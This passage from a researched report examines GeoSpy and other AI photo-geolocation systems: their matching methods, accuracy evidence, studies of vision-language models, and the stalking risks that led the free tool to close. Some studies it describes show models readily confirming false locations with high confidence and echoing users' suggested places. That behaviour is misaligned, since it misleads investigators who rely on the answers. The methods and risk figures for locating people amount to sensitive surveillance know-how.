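Even inside the covered area, a photo needs to show something that also appears in a stored image. Berton and Masone found that matching often failed on a Mapillary collection in which the stored images faced one way along a road and the test photos faced the other. They consider this easy to fix by collecting images in several directions. Photos taken away from the road are a harder problem. Lindenberger and colleagues tested their network on pictures from cameras carried on foot, and with ordinary image matching it placed only 21.5% within 200 metres of where they were taken. Many of those pictures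 showed little more than a nearby façade, and the network's training had favoured rural roads over city centres, so the figure probably understates what a system built for cities could do. Even so, the result suggests that GeoSpy could struggle with pictures its users upload from pavements, car parks and gardens.

Aerial images can fill some of the gaps. Lindenberger and colleagues built a database for the United Kingdom and Ireland from overhead images alone, without retraining their network. Their best version placed 27.4% of street photos within 200 metres of where they were taken. This is much less accurate than using street images, because aerial images usually don't show façades. GeoSpy's descriptions of Superbolt mention only street-level images.

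Old reference images also cause errors. *SCD4VPR* (2026), a paper on keeping image databases up to date, notes that matching gets worse as the stored images and the new photo look less alike, especially between seasons. After a shop closes or a building comes down, the reference image of the correct location may look less like the photo than an image of another street does. Adding every new image to the database keeps it growing and slows searches. Deleting old images is also a problem, because an investigator with a ten-year-old photo may need a reference image from the same period.

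GeoSpy says its database receives new images continuously. Bee Maps adds that a police force wanting newer pictures of its area can put its own cameras on the road. Bee Maps has a commercial interest in this solution because it sells both the images and the cameras, but a customer can indeed improve the system in its own area by collecting more images, without waiting for a better network.

### Ranking the closest matches again

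When two streets differ only in small details, their embeddings can be almost equally close to the photo's. Many systems therefore use embeddings to make a shortlist, then examine the candidates more carefully. This second step, called reranking, would take too long for millions of images but is practical for a dozen or a hundred.

*Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied database matching to photos from anywhere in the world. For each photo, the system normally collects up to twelve candidates from a database of 4.12 million Flickr images. It chooses eight by their closeness to the photo in the embeddings of a network trained for geolocation, and two by their closeness in those of a general image network. It finds the last two by comparing the photo with embeddings of coordinates instead of images.

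A separate network then scores each candidate using the new photo, the candidate's image and coordinates, and a summary of street-level images taken nearby. Chuzhoy and colleagues compare this to a person checking a likely spot in Google Street View to see whether the surroundings fit. The system returns the coordinates of the highest-scoring candidate.

On YFCC4k, one of the Flickr collections used to test PIGEOTTO, the second step raised the share of photos placed within 1 km from 9.1% to 33.0% and cut the median error from 263 km to 85 km. The share within 750 km rose much less, from 65.8% to 71.8%. This is consistent with the first search often finding the right part of the world but picking the wrong image there.

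Some of the gain may instead come from comparing the photo with other images. The full system did this, while the version without reranking only chose the location whose coordinates best fitted the photo. Reranking also helps most when the correct place is already in the database, and in the Flickr test, a stored photo may show the same place as the test photo. Chuzhoy and colleagues ran another test with street-level images in which no stored image was within 1 km of a test photo. There, reranking raised the share located within 25 km from 32.1% to 35.6%, compared with a rise from 29.0% to 44.4% on YFCC4k.

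The extra step can be fast. Pinpoint took about 0.1 seconds per photo. The same researchers measured 288 seconds for the ranking alone in GeoRanker, an earlier system that ranks the candidates with a vision-language model. Both systems placed about 33% of the YFCC4k photos within 1 km. This somewhat supports Heinen's preference for specialised geolocation models, at least for this part of the task.

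Within a single city, the benefits are less clear. In *To Match or Not to Match* (2025), Sferrazza, Berton and colleagues started with the 100 images that MegaLoc ranked closest to each photo. They then used other programs to find points that each image shared with the photo, such as the corner of a window or the edge of a sign. A geometric check discarded pairs of points that did not fit a consistent change of viewpoint, and the images with the most remaining pairs moved to the top. The table gives the results for San Francisco with one of these programs, LoFTR. A match counts as correct if it is within 25 metres of where the photo was taken.

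| Test photos | MegaLoc's first match correct | Correct match among the first 100 | First match correct after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photos from Flickr | 95.3% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| 598 phone photos | 94.8% | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| 466 night photos | 52.8% | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| 76 photos with the view partly blocked | 51.3% | 92.1% | 60.5% |

Reranking improved the results for difficult photos but slightly worsened them for easy ones. A wrong place can have more matching points than the right one. In one example, the researchers found 26 consistent points between a photo and the wrong place but only 7 between the photo and the right one. They recommend counting the points first to judge how reliable a match is, and changing the order only when the first match looks doubtful. The gain on partly blocked views amounts to only seven photos, so its exact size is unreliable.

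MegaLoc's scores show how well matching can work under good conditions. NetVLAD, a standard system from 2016, found the correct place for only 40.1% of the same Flickr photos. But MegaLoc's training included other images of San Francisco, and Berton and Masone note that popular test collections always include a stored image within 25 metres of each photo. A user's photo may have no stored image nearby, for example if it was taken in an alley that no mapping car has entered. MegaLoc also scores far lower on night photos than on ordinary ones, although GeoSpy lists low light among the problems it had to overcome for Superbolt.

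Chuzhoy and colleagues withheld their trained models because of possible misuse, as did Lindenberger and colleagues, whereas Berton and Masone released MegaLoc to the public. Anyone with the necessary skills can therefore obtain a strong matching network, but they would still lack a dense, recent collection of located images for the area they want to search.

Some errors remain after careful comparison. Sferrazza and colleagues examined wrong matches with unusually many points in common and found pairs of places that looked almost identical, as well as images that probably had incorrect GPS coordinates. If an image's coordinates are wrong, the system can match a photo to the right building and still return the wrong location. A person can catch this mistake by looking up the coordinates on a map and comparing the surroundings with the photo, as in geolocation by hand.

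It is unclear from GeoSpy's posts whether Superbolt ranks its matches a second time. Re-ranking them with stored points would greatly enlarge the database. According to *ImLoc*, detailed descriptions of 1,000 points take up 256 kilobytes per image, more than a compressed copy of the picture. That is a thousand times the 256 bytes in the earlier example, so 5 million images would need 1.28 terabytes.

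### From a rough area to an address

In GeoSpy Pro, geoestimation narrows the area that Superbolt has to search. If other evidence already identifies the city, an investigator can go straight to matching.

GeoSpy illustrates this with a car advertisement on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. The company says that thieves often sell stolen cars online and that their photos may show where the car is parked. Its example was an ordinary listing that gave the location as San Francisco and showed buildings behind the car. San Francisco was in the reference database, and Superbolt returned a latitude and longitude. The company entered these coordinates in Google Maps and found the same buildings. According to the title of the company's post, the process took 30 seconds.

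The example is plausible, given how well public systems work in San Francisco, but the conditions were favourable. The company chose the listing, the seller had already named the city, and GeoSpy ran its public demonstration of Superbolt in San Francisco. One success there is little evidence of how well the tool would locate a photo from a smaller town with older or sparser images.

When the city is unknown and has to be estimated, a wrong estimate makes the match wrong too. PIGEOTTO placed 36.7% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 25 km. MegaLoc found the right spot for 95.3% of the Flickr photos of San Francisco. If matching worked as well on the photos PIGEOTTO placed within 25 km, only about 35% of all photos would be located correctly, even with a dense database for every city on Earth. The calculation is rough because it combines different test collections and allows only one estimate per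 photo. An investigator can try several cities, but each search produces another closest match, and someone has to check whether it shows the same place.

Graylark also says GeoSpy can locate some photos taken indoors. 404 Media reports that the tool can sometimes identify the specific address even when a photo shows no windows or view of the street. Silverman writes in the investigative newsletter Indicator that Heinen has used LinkedIn to showcase GeoSpy locating indoor photos. Because the company chose these demonstrations, they cannot establish how often the tool succeeds with indoor photos.

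## How far the accuracy claims can be checked

Graylark published accuracy figures and demonstrations for GeoSpy, but not the results behind them. Journalists tried the tool on a few photos. Researchers ran larger tests and published detailed results, but nearly all of these studies covered comparable systems rather than GeoSpy.

### The company's claims

Graylark claimed an accuracy of 1 to 25 km for geoestimation and "as close as 1 meter" for Superbolt. SlashGear describes an improvement from city-level accuracy to within a few feet. None of these figures is a success rate, so "1 to 25 km" could describe every guess, half of them or only the good ones. To check that range, an outsider would need to know which photos the company used, how it chose them and what share of the guesses fell within the stated distance, as Haas and colleagues reported for PIGEON.

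Demonstrations have the same weakness, because a viewer can't tell how many other photos the software failed on. In December 2024, Graylark released a teaser video for GeoSpy Vision, a feature for analysing the contents of a picture. Given a picture of a Mazda pickup parked in a residential part of San Francisco, the software gave the truck's make and year, its type of wheels and the addresses of the houses. If the video is genuine, the software could do this at least once, in the city where the company also publicly demonstrated Superbolt.

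### Journalists' trials of GeoSpy

404 Media chose its own test images, which makes its trials more independent. GeoSpy named the right city in both known results, which date from January 2025. But the San Francisco street scene contained a legible hotel sign, and New York is a sensible first guess for grainy footage of a big American city. FlowingData doesn't report how far the estimate was from the camera for either image, so the trials don't test the claimed accuracy of 1 to 25 km.

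Two successes are also weak evidence of how often a tool succeeds. If GeoSpy named the right city for half of all photos, it would get two out of two right a quarter of the time. With a success rate of 22%, it would do so for about one pair of photos in 20. Even ten out of ten would have about the same one-in-20 chance if the true rate were 74%. 404 Media wrote that the tool worked "with high accuracy", but it based its overall assessment partly on conversations with users and investors.

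A few trials can show that a capability exists. Someone with a free GeoSpy account and no training could upload a photo of a stranger in the street and learn which city it was taken in. One such success matters for privacy, but a police force can't use it to estimate how many of its next hundred photos the tool will place correctly.

### A university test from 2024

*Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares GeoSpy with two specialised geolocation models based on CLIP, StreetCLIP and GeoCLIP, and two general vision-language models, GPT-4o and LLaVA. It used the version of GeoSpy online in July 2024, before Graylark announced Superbolt, so its results concern the old free tool.

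The photos came from four public collections of between 237 and 26,000 images. The researchers gave the general models a plain instruction, an instruction with worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) published a revised, peer-reviewed version in *Mission* a year later. The table compares the two versions, using the step-by-step results for the general models.

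| System | Within 1 km, 2024 | Within 1 km, 2025 | Within 25 km, 2024 | Within 25 km, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoSpy | 24.5% | 25.0% | 52.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 23.2% | 46.9% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA | 22.9% | 18.4% | 50.5% | 39.1% |
| GeoCLIP | 21.3% | 12.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| StreetCLIP | 19.7% | 10.2% | 49.8% | 28.7% |

GeoSpy came first in both versions. It placed about a quarter of the photos within 1 km and just over half within 25 km. Nearly half of its guesses were therefore off by more than 25 km, the upper end of Graylark's range.

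The researchers also scored each system with the GeoGuessr formula on three of the collections. Between the two versions, the scores of StreetCLIP and GeoCLIP fell by exactly 1,000.0 points on all three, while GeoSpy's did not change. Repeating the tests would be unlikely to lower all six scores by the same round number so, whatever the reason for the change, GeoSpy's large lead over the specialised systems in the 2025 version is unreliable.

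The 2024 version includes a second test on 20,000 images from a collection the researchers compiled. GeoSpy placed 25.5% of them within 1 km of the correct location and 53.7% within 25 km. At all five standard distances, its score was exactly one percentage point higher than in the first test, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance with different photos.

The mean error given for GeoSpy in this test, 110.3 km, is also impossible. In the same table, 15.3% of its guesses missed by 200 to 750 km, 8.9% by 750 to 2,500 km and 1.7% by more than 2,500 km. Even if each of these guesses missed by the minimum distance in its range, they alone would add about 140 km to the mean (0.153 × 200 + 0.089 × 750 + 0.017 × 2,500). The 2025 version gives an impossibly high mean error, 499.3 km, for ETHAN, the researchers' own system. Given its other scores, the mean could be at most about 336 km, even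 if the worst guesses were on the far side of the Earth.

Liu and colleagues removed indoor scenes from their own collection. They compared views facing in four directions and dropped a set if the views were too similar, as they tend to be inside a room. For the 2025 version, they also searched the image descriptions for words such as "room" and "bed". The results therefore don't measure accuracy on indoor photos, which Graylark presented as one of GeoSpy's strengths.

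The public collections pose a different problem because GeoSpy may have been trained on some of the test photos. The collections consist largely of Flickr photos, and Graylark used Flickr photos for training. The general models may also have been trained on the test photos. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely test such models on images that appear in no public dataset.

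This is still the most detailed outside test of the early GeoSpy. "About half within 25 km" is a plausible rough figure for outdoor photos, but it can't support a precise ranking or show how well Superbolt or the later product worked.

### Bellingcat's trials of general models

Anyone who lost access to GeoSpy could still upload a photo to a chatbot. In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photos and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search. The photos were unpublished and the prompt was "Where was this photo taken?", according to *Saturday OSINT Special!*, an online summary. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the others did worse.

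Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with newer models, bringing the total to 24. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's article by a network for investigative journalists, explains the design. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside, and only some showed signs or distinctive buildings. Bellingcat left out five photos it had published in the meantime. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a correct and specific place, such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark, and 0 meant the model made no attempt.

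Google AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine that answers with a Gemini model, did best, overtaking the winner of the June trial, OpenAI's o4-mini-high. GPT-5, then new, did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. On a photo of a street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high named the correct street, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. The €200-a-month GPT-5 Pro did no better than o4-mini-high on five of the hardest photos.

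One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right but placed the photo in Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed it on a beach in France. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. The Scheveningen answers are a typical mistake, based on the most striking object without accounting for the dunes around it.

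The trials have the advantage of fresh photos, but they used only 20. If one model gets a photo completely right and another doesn't attempt it, that photo alone changes the difference between their averages by half a point. Guessing could also apparently raise a model's score, because 0 was reserved for no attempt. A 10 required only the right neighbourhood, whereas Superbolt was supposed to find the address. Bellingcat didn't include GeoSpy, so the trials can't show whether it would have beaten AI Mode.

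### Social media photos and street views

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on four collections of photos in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025). Their headline figure of 61% is the score of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on photos resembling those on social media. GPT-4.1 did much worse on the other collections.

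| Collection | Radius | GPT-4.1's share of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPTGeoChat (similar to social media photos) | 1 km | 61.0% |
| IM2GPS | 1 km | 23.2% |
| IM2GPS3k | 1 km | 19.1% |
| OSV5 (street views from around the world) | 100 km | 11.6% |

The contrast is greater than it looks, because a circle with a 100 km radius has 10,000 times the area of one with a 1 km radius. About 85% of the images in GPTGeoChat contain text, such as shop names, and roughly half are from the United States. A model that can match a sign to a known business has a good chance of placing the photo. The street views in OSV5 come from 225 countries and territories, and many contain no clue as useful as a shop name.

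The 61% is also less exact than it appears. GPTGeoChat has 1,000 images, but all 25 models scored whole-number percentages on it. This would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 images and suggests that the researchers used only 100. In that case, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and GPT-4.1's lead over the two models with 60% is too small to be meaningful.

Refusals also make the ranking harder to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable coordinates for 61.4% of the images, mostly because it declined to help, and it placed only 24% of the GPTGeoChat photos within 1 km. The same model on a higher setting won Bellingcat's June test. A low score can therefore reflect a company's restrictions or the wording of the request as much as a lack of geographical knowledge.

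Accuracy also varies by location. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found them more accurate in North America and western Europe than in regions with less data. The models also did best on outdoor, urban, street-level photos and those with landmarks. *GeoAgent* (2026) found a similar regional bias at 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right country 26 percentage points less often in developing regions than in developed ones.

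In that test, six models could turn the camera and move along the street before answering. They named the right country in 52% to 81% of cases and the right city in 14% to 50%. Looking around helped most when the first guess was fairly close, and models that first guessed the wrong part of the world rarely corrected it. The median first guess was 847 km off in rounds that ended with the right city and 2,341 km off in the others.

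### Models that confirm a wrong location

An investigator often has a place in mind and wants to know whether a photo fits it. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested five models on this task, using 100 street photos from 30 cities. They gave each model a photo and the name of a place, and asked whether the camera had been within 150 metres of that place. Some of the places were that close, and the others were between 150 metres and 6 km away.

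The models accepted 69.9% of the true claims and 37.7% of the false ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted the fewest false claims, 13.1%, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 61.1% of the false claims. When Zhang and Wang replaced the photo with one from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims, and with a plain grey image they accepted none. So the models were using the photos, and they could usually detect the wrong continent but had trouble detecting the wrong street.

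To separate this ability from a general tendency to say yes, the researchers used a measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a model accepts and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model accepts true and false claims equally often, d′ is 0. By convention, a d′ of 1 is the minimum for telling the two apart reliably.

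When the falsely claimed location was 150 to 300 metres from the camera, the five models together had a d′ of 0.33, where d′ measures how well they distinguished true claims from false ones. The published scores imply that they accepted about 58% of these false claims, compared with 70% of the true ones. The best model at this distance, a version of Gemini Flash, had a d′ of only 0.68. At 3 to 6 km, d′ for all five models was 1.20, and they still accepted about a quarter of the false claims.

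A "yes" from such a model is weak evidence. If an investigator thinks a photo is equally likely to show either of two streets 200 metres apart, a "yes" for one of them raises its probability from 50% to only about 55%. The model's stated confidence doesn't help much either, because 83.8% of the wrong "yes" answers came with a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with 9.8%.

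Suggestions also influence the answers to open questions. In a second experiment, Zhang and Wang told the models, truthfully but imprecisely, that the user had taken the photo near a certain place. When the photo contained few clues, the typical answer was as far from the true location as the suggested place was, as would be expected if the model simply repeated the suggestion. A warning that the user might be wrong improved the answers for clearer photos by about 4 percentage points but made no measurable difference for the difficult ones. Investigators would do better to ask for a location before mentioning their own theory.

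### Heinen's case against language models

Heinen implied in his remark to Silverman about chainsaws and scalpels that general models are too crude for this work. He sells a specialized tool, so his opinion needs testing. The results support it for some tasks but not for others.

General models compete strongly with specialised ones at estimating an approximate location. GPT-4.1 placed 19.1% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 1 km of their true location, while the specialised PIGEOTTO placed 11.3%. In the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, GeoSpy beat GPT-4o by less than 2 percentage points at the same distance. These photos are old and public, so memorisation may have helped both the general models and GeoSpy.

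Newer models can often place a city photo in the right neighbourhood. In *GeoContext*, Gemini Flash's answers without any hint were within 1 km of the correct place 91.5% of the time at the easier locations and 47.2% at the harder ones. Zhang and Wang chose only dense, walkable city centres. They also used these same answers to sort the locations into easier and harder, which exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

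Georgia Tech (2026) describes a comparison of AI models with three expert GeoGuessr players, who each located 500 images and wrote down their reasons. The best models were nearly as accurate as the experts but struggled to explain how they had found the locations. Alan Ritter, one of the researchers, recalls that OpenAI had played down GPT-4 Vision's ability to locate anything beyond cities and famous monuments. His group found that such models were among the best available, which suggests that companies can underestimate a system's accuracy.

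Heinen's argument is stronger for exact addresses. A general model can learn what houses in a certain suburb look like, but it has no complete set of street images to compare with the photo. Superbolt was built to make that comparison. Specialised ranking can also be much faster, as Pinpoint showed, and a system that always returns coordinates is easier to use than one that sometimes refuses.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, similarly found that models reasoning in words did well with explicit clues such as signs and landmarks, while database matching did better with subtle patterns. They then added clues from the matched images to the written reasoning used for training, which improved the results for many photos.

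This also shows why the choice between a language model and a specialised tool is becoming less clear. GeoRanker, the matching system in that study, relies on a vision-language model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built Geo-Detective, a program in which a vision-language model chooses a strategy for each photo and can run a reverse image search. The tool that won Bellingcat's August test was part of a search engine. A language model with access to Superbolt's database could combine the strengths of both, and Heinen's comparison doesn't rule that out.

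### False matches in a large database

A matching tool can be right in almost every comparison and still get a photo's location wrong, because it makes so many comparisons for each photo. Graylark has not published a false-match rate for Superbolt, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose the system compares a photo with 5 million stored images and wrongly accepts one in every million images of other places. The expected number of false matches is:

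5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5

If the correct place is in the database and the system finds it, the investigator has six candidates on average, and only one is correct. If nothing else distinguishes them, each has about a 17% chance of being correct. If the photo comes from a different city, all the candidates are wrong. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the chance of no false matches is only about 0.7%, assuming that the errors are independent.

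Other information can change this. If a witness has already narrowed the location to one district with 50,000 stored images, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.05. A single match is then right about 95% of the time, provided the witness is correct and the district's images include the right place. The reliability of a match therefore depends heavily on how much of the map the system searched and why it searched that area.

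Real errors are less regular than those in this example. Several false matches may show the same wrong building from different angles, and a suburb of identical houses will produce far more false matches than an old town centre. A good system ranks its candidates, and the right one may well come first. But a user who sees only the top result can't tell whether it was the only plausible match or narrowly beat five others.

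### Leads and evidence

GeoSpy's results could be useful as leads even with a high error rate. A lead is a reason to examine a place, while evidence has to support the conclusion that the photo shows that place, in a way that other people can check. If a tool gives five candidate streets and one is right, an investigator can look at all five in Street View within minutes instead of searching a whole city.

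In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*, the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office said early testing showed promise for "developing investigative leads". Producing leads is a reasonable standard for the tool, but the email gives no numbers. Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, takes a similar view of general models. Willison (2025) quotes him comparing them to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster. Higgins adds that the cook still has to check the result.

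A check of GeoSpy's answer needs to be independent of the tool. A chatbot is a poor choice for this because models readily accept a false location. A fluent explanation doesn't confirm the location either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, mistook a photo of floods in Spain for one of Venice. The researchers noticed that after one wrong conclusion, a model's later steps often built on the mistake, so all the reasons in a long explanation may depend on the same error.

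A person can instead check the suggested place against maps and street images, as in geolocation by hand. Differences matter as well as similarities, because the software chose the place for its resemblance to the photo. The other candidates need the same check. Records that don't depend on the picture, such as a licence-plate reading or a witness's account, add more support than a second program that analyses the same pixels.

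## Public access, stalking requests and the closure

GeoSpy was free and open to the public from December 2023 to January 2025, so both fact-checkers and stalkers could use it. A rough location is more useful to a stalker, who can visit all five candidate streets, than to a fact-checker, who has to issue a correction after publishing the wrong one.

### The open period

The free version took no training to use. In *Explore the World through your Photos with GeoSpy.AI*, Singh describes uploading a photo. The site glitched a lot before it returned the right country and almost the right city. Graylark warned visitors that the tool was still in testing and was for fun rather than serious purposes, and it disclaimed liability for any problems. It told people with professional needs to wait for GeoSpy Pro.

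Bee Maps gives an unconfirmed figure of more than half a million monthly users. If that covers the same period as Heinen's 120,000 searches a day, the average user uploaded about seven photos a month, which would fit a crowd of mostly curious people trying a new tool. Some used it to cheat at GeoGuessr, and YouTubers made videos trying to defeat it with harder and harder pictures. 404 Media describes one in which GeoSpy correctly located a nondescript field in South Africa.

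GeoSpy also made mistakes. When 404 Media uploaded a photo of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires, the tool placed it too far south, in Huntington Beach. Its written explanation cited hotels along the shore and the shape of the coastline, so a user who didn't know the area could easily have believed the answer.

Graylark was planning to sell to the police well before it closed the free site. In July 2024, Heinen told users on Discord, a group-chat service, that the company was working on something for law enforcement. In September he called the public site "a demo", as 404 Media reports, and wrote that the police models were the real work. The Los Angeles police asked for a licence in October.

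### Requests to find people

404 Media published its investigation around 20 January 2025. Its reporters found members of GeoSpy's Discord server asking one another for help locating particular people, including specific women. Some wanted to know where a "friend" worked or where certain YouTubers lived. Other members often refused and called the requests stalking. One asked a user why they wanted to find a girl's house.

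Heinen also objected when a user wrote about possibly getting paid to stalk people as a private investigator, answering "Not in my server". GeoSpy was still open to everyone when another user asked whether it could add pictures of hotel rooms and car interiors, or let people upload their own reference images. Heinen replied that it had the ability but that this could cause problems. When the user asked which ones, he named stalking first.

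The messages show that some users wanted to find people without their consent, but not that anyone succeeded. 404 Media writes that police officers, security companies and stalkers could use the technology and in some cases already were using it, though the article identifies no victim and describes no case in which a stalker found someone with GeoSpy.

The number of requests on Discord is a poor measure of how common misuse was, because someone could upload a photo to the website without leaving a message for reporters to find. Some of those who asked for help may have done so because the free tool gave them only a city. Heinen could remove messages from the chat, but that didn't stop the people who wrote them from using the site. GeoSpy had half a million monthly users, so if, hypothetically, one in 10,000 wanted to track somebody, that would be 50 people in a month.

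### The closure

Graylark shut down the free version a day after 404 Media contacted Heinen for comment. He didn't respond to the questions. The new terms on the website required people to request access and limited it to qualified police agencies, other government bodies and business customers.

The timing strongly suggests that the reporters' questions triggered the closure, but they may not have been the only reason. Graylark already had a more powerful product to sell, and the free site, used by hobbyists, earned little and ran up large computing bills. SlashGear sees the change as both risk management and a major business opportunity. It also notes that Heinen and the company often reposted alarmed reactions to GeoSpy on X, including one that called it "absolutely terrifying". A company that only wanted to calm fears about its product would be unlikely to share such posts, but they could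 attract police customers.

It is unclear how far the closure shut out journalists. The terms in January 2025 didn't mention them, and SlashGear quotes a later company message that GeoSpy was "only for law enforcement and government". However, Bee Maps lists journalists among the users of Superbolt, and Graylark's website at one point included them among the customers eligible for GeoSpy Pro. Even if Graylark accepted some newsrooms, a small one that had used the free tool now had to apply and probably pay. By August 2025, according to Silverman, the public could use only a game in which players guess locations.

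### How the tool lowered the barrier

Few people are skilled at locating photos by hand, and most of those who are have no wish to stalk anyone. Before GeoSpy, a would-be stalker who lacked this skill had to learn it or explain the request to an expert, who could refuse. GeoSpy let them locate photos without doing either.

It also reduced the time needed to locate each photo. People have reason to spend an evening on one picture only if it matters a great deal, but a tool that answers in seconds lets them try every photo on someone's profile. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about general AI models in *GEO-Detective*, writing that attacks that expose a person's location used to be limited in scale because they required expertise and manual work.

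Having many photos also makes up for some of the tool's inaccuracy, so GeoSpy can be fairly reliable about someone who posts often even if half its guesses are wrong. Suppose someone posts ten outdoor pictures from around their home town, and GeoSpy has an even chance of placing each one within 25 km. If the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least three of the ten guesses will be that close. The wrong guesses would usually be scattered over the map, so a group of three in one area would stand out. In practice the errors aren't fully independent, because pictures of the same landscape can all lead to the same mistake.

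The harm a rough location can do depends on what the person seeking it already knows. A neighbour or colleague learns nothing from the name of the city, but someone who has moved away to escape a violent former partner may need to keep the city secret. Once a pursuer knows it, searching by hand for a shop sign or an unusual building becomes much more practical.

Many ordinary pictures contain enough clues for this. Zhang and colleagues observed how people locate photos and built a scoring system that estimates how easy a photo is to locate. Every photo starts with 50 points. A landmark adds 30, distinctive architecture 15, some readable text 10, good image quality 5 and an urban setting 5, while an indoor scene loses 10. A good-quality picture of a distinctive building on a city street, with some text and a few other clues, scores at least 85 out of 100 and counts as easy, even without a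 landmark. The weights are the researchers' estimates, but they show why leaving famous buildings out of a picture offers little protection.

### The case for open access

Fact-checkers used the free tool for serious work, which Graylark's disclaimer advised against. On the eve of Ghana's general election in December 2024, a user on X shared a video that supposedly showed members of the governing New Patriotic Party on a health walk in Tottenham, north London. Shaban (2024) reports in *Election 2024* that a coalition of Ghanaian fact-checkers noticed someone had added the sound of people singing, then ran the video through GeoSpy. The tool placed it near the National Gallery in central London, and the fact-checkers rated the claim false.

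This was a useful result for a team that dealt with 18 claims in one day. But the National Gallery is only about 10 km from Tottenham, well within the error range Graylark gave for the free version, so a rough estimate could not have ruled out Tottenham. The result is convincing only if GeoSpy recognised something specific, such as a well-known building, which anyone could then have confirmed in Street View. The coalition's published explanation doesn't mention such a check.

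SlashGear also reports that journalists used GeoSpy against disinformation in the United States and the investigator Nathaniel Fried used it to track the cybercrime group LockBit. 404 Media describes a video in which Heinen gave more examples, including checking advertisements for flats that were falsely listed as being in a certain city. In many such cases, the user is an outsider investigating someone with more money or power, and would lose the tool if only governments and companies had access.

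A fact-checker who had used GeoSpy wrote in Deepfake Watch's *A New Privacy Nightmare* that the tool handled the newsroom's pictures fairly well, with a few misses. The writer worried about stalkers, and that authoritarian governments might track activists and journalists through their photos, but still hoped that fact-checkers would keep access and that GeoSpy wouldn't end up behind "a massive paywall".

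These benefits were probably uneven. Graylark advertised that its coverage was strongest in the United States, where newsrooms generally have more resources. GIJN's *How Generative AI Is Helping Fact-Checkers Flag Election Disinformation*, based on interviews with fact-checkers in Norway, Georgia and Ghana, concludes that AI tools were less useful in the Global South. The free tool may have been less accurate for a team in Ghana than for one in the United States.

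The main argument against open access is that it harms stalking victims more than closure would harm fact-checkers. A fact-checker without GeoSpy can usually still locate a video by hand, more slowly, or ask a colleague for help. The person in a stalker's photo has no say and may never learn that anyone looked up the location. Keeping the tool open can therefore be wrong even if almost everyone uses it harmlessly. The counterargument is that an election rumour can spread before anyone has time to locate the video by hand, so a fact-check sometimes has to be fast to be useful.

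Deutsche Welle's *Geolocation Tool SPOT* describes SPOT, the German broadcaster's free tool for searching OpenStreetMap, a public map database, from a written description. An investigator might ask for a church within 100 metres of a building with at least ten storeys. The user still has to look at the photo, decide which features matter and estimate the distances, so using SPOT takes some skill. That requirement offers less protection against misuse than it used to, because a user can now have a vision-language model write the description.

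### Publishing the code but not the model

University researchers faced a similar choice before Graylark did. A geolocation model consists of code, which sets out how the network works, and weights, the numbers the network learns during training. A user who has both can start locating photos almost immediately, while one who has only the code must first collect suitable images and train the network.

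Haas and colleagues released PIGEON's code so that other academics could check the work, but withheld the weights. They listed benefits for navigation, geography teaching and investigative journalism alongside threats to privacy, and wrote that military uses deserved particular scrutiny. As far as they knew, theirs was the first leading paper in the field in five years without military funding. They acknowledged that PIGEON couldn't reliably identify a street, so their caution was mostly about what more precise systems might do later.

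Withholding PIGEON's weights stopped people who could download a model but not train one, but Heinen, an AI engineer, had GeoSpy online about five months after the PIGEON paper appeared. It is unclear whether he used the published code. The protection failed once one capable person put a similar tool on a public website, where anyone could use it without technical skill. Researchers who withhold weights control only their own model, so public access depends on the least cautious developer able to build another.

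Pinpoint would be even easier to reproduce, and a competent programmer could probably do it without the resources of a large company. Chuzhoy and colleagues also published their code but withheld the weights, citing surveillance, stalking and doxxing (exposing someone's private details online). However, they trained the system on two existing collections, the Flickr photos that it searches and 5.1 million street-level images. They started with an image network that others had already trained, and ran all their experiments on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers.

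Withholding the weights still has some value, since most stalkers are not machine-learning engineers, but how much depends on what is already available. GeoCLIP, an older model that other research groups run themselves, places 14.1% of the IM2GPS3k photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with Pinpoint's 20.5%. On YFCC4k the gap is much wider, 9.6% against 33.0%. Chuzhoy and colleagues made a considerable improvement harder to obtain, but the basic ability to locate photos was already available.

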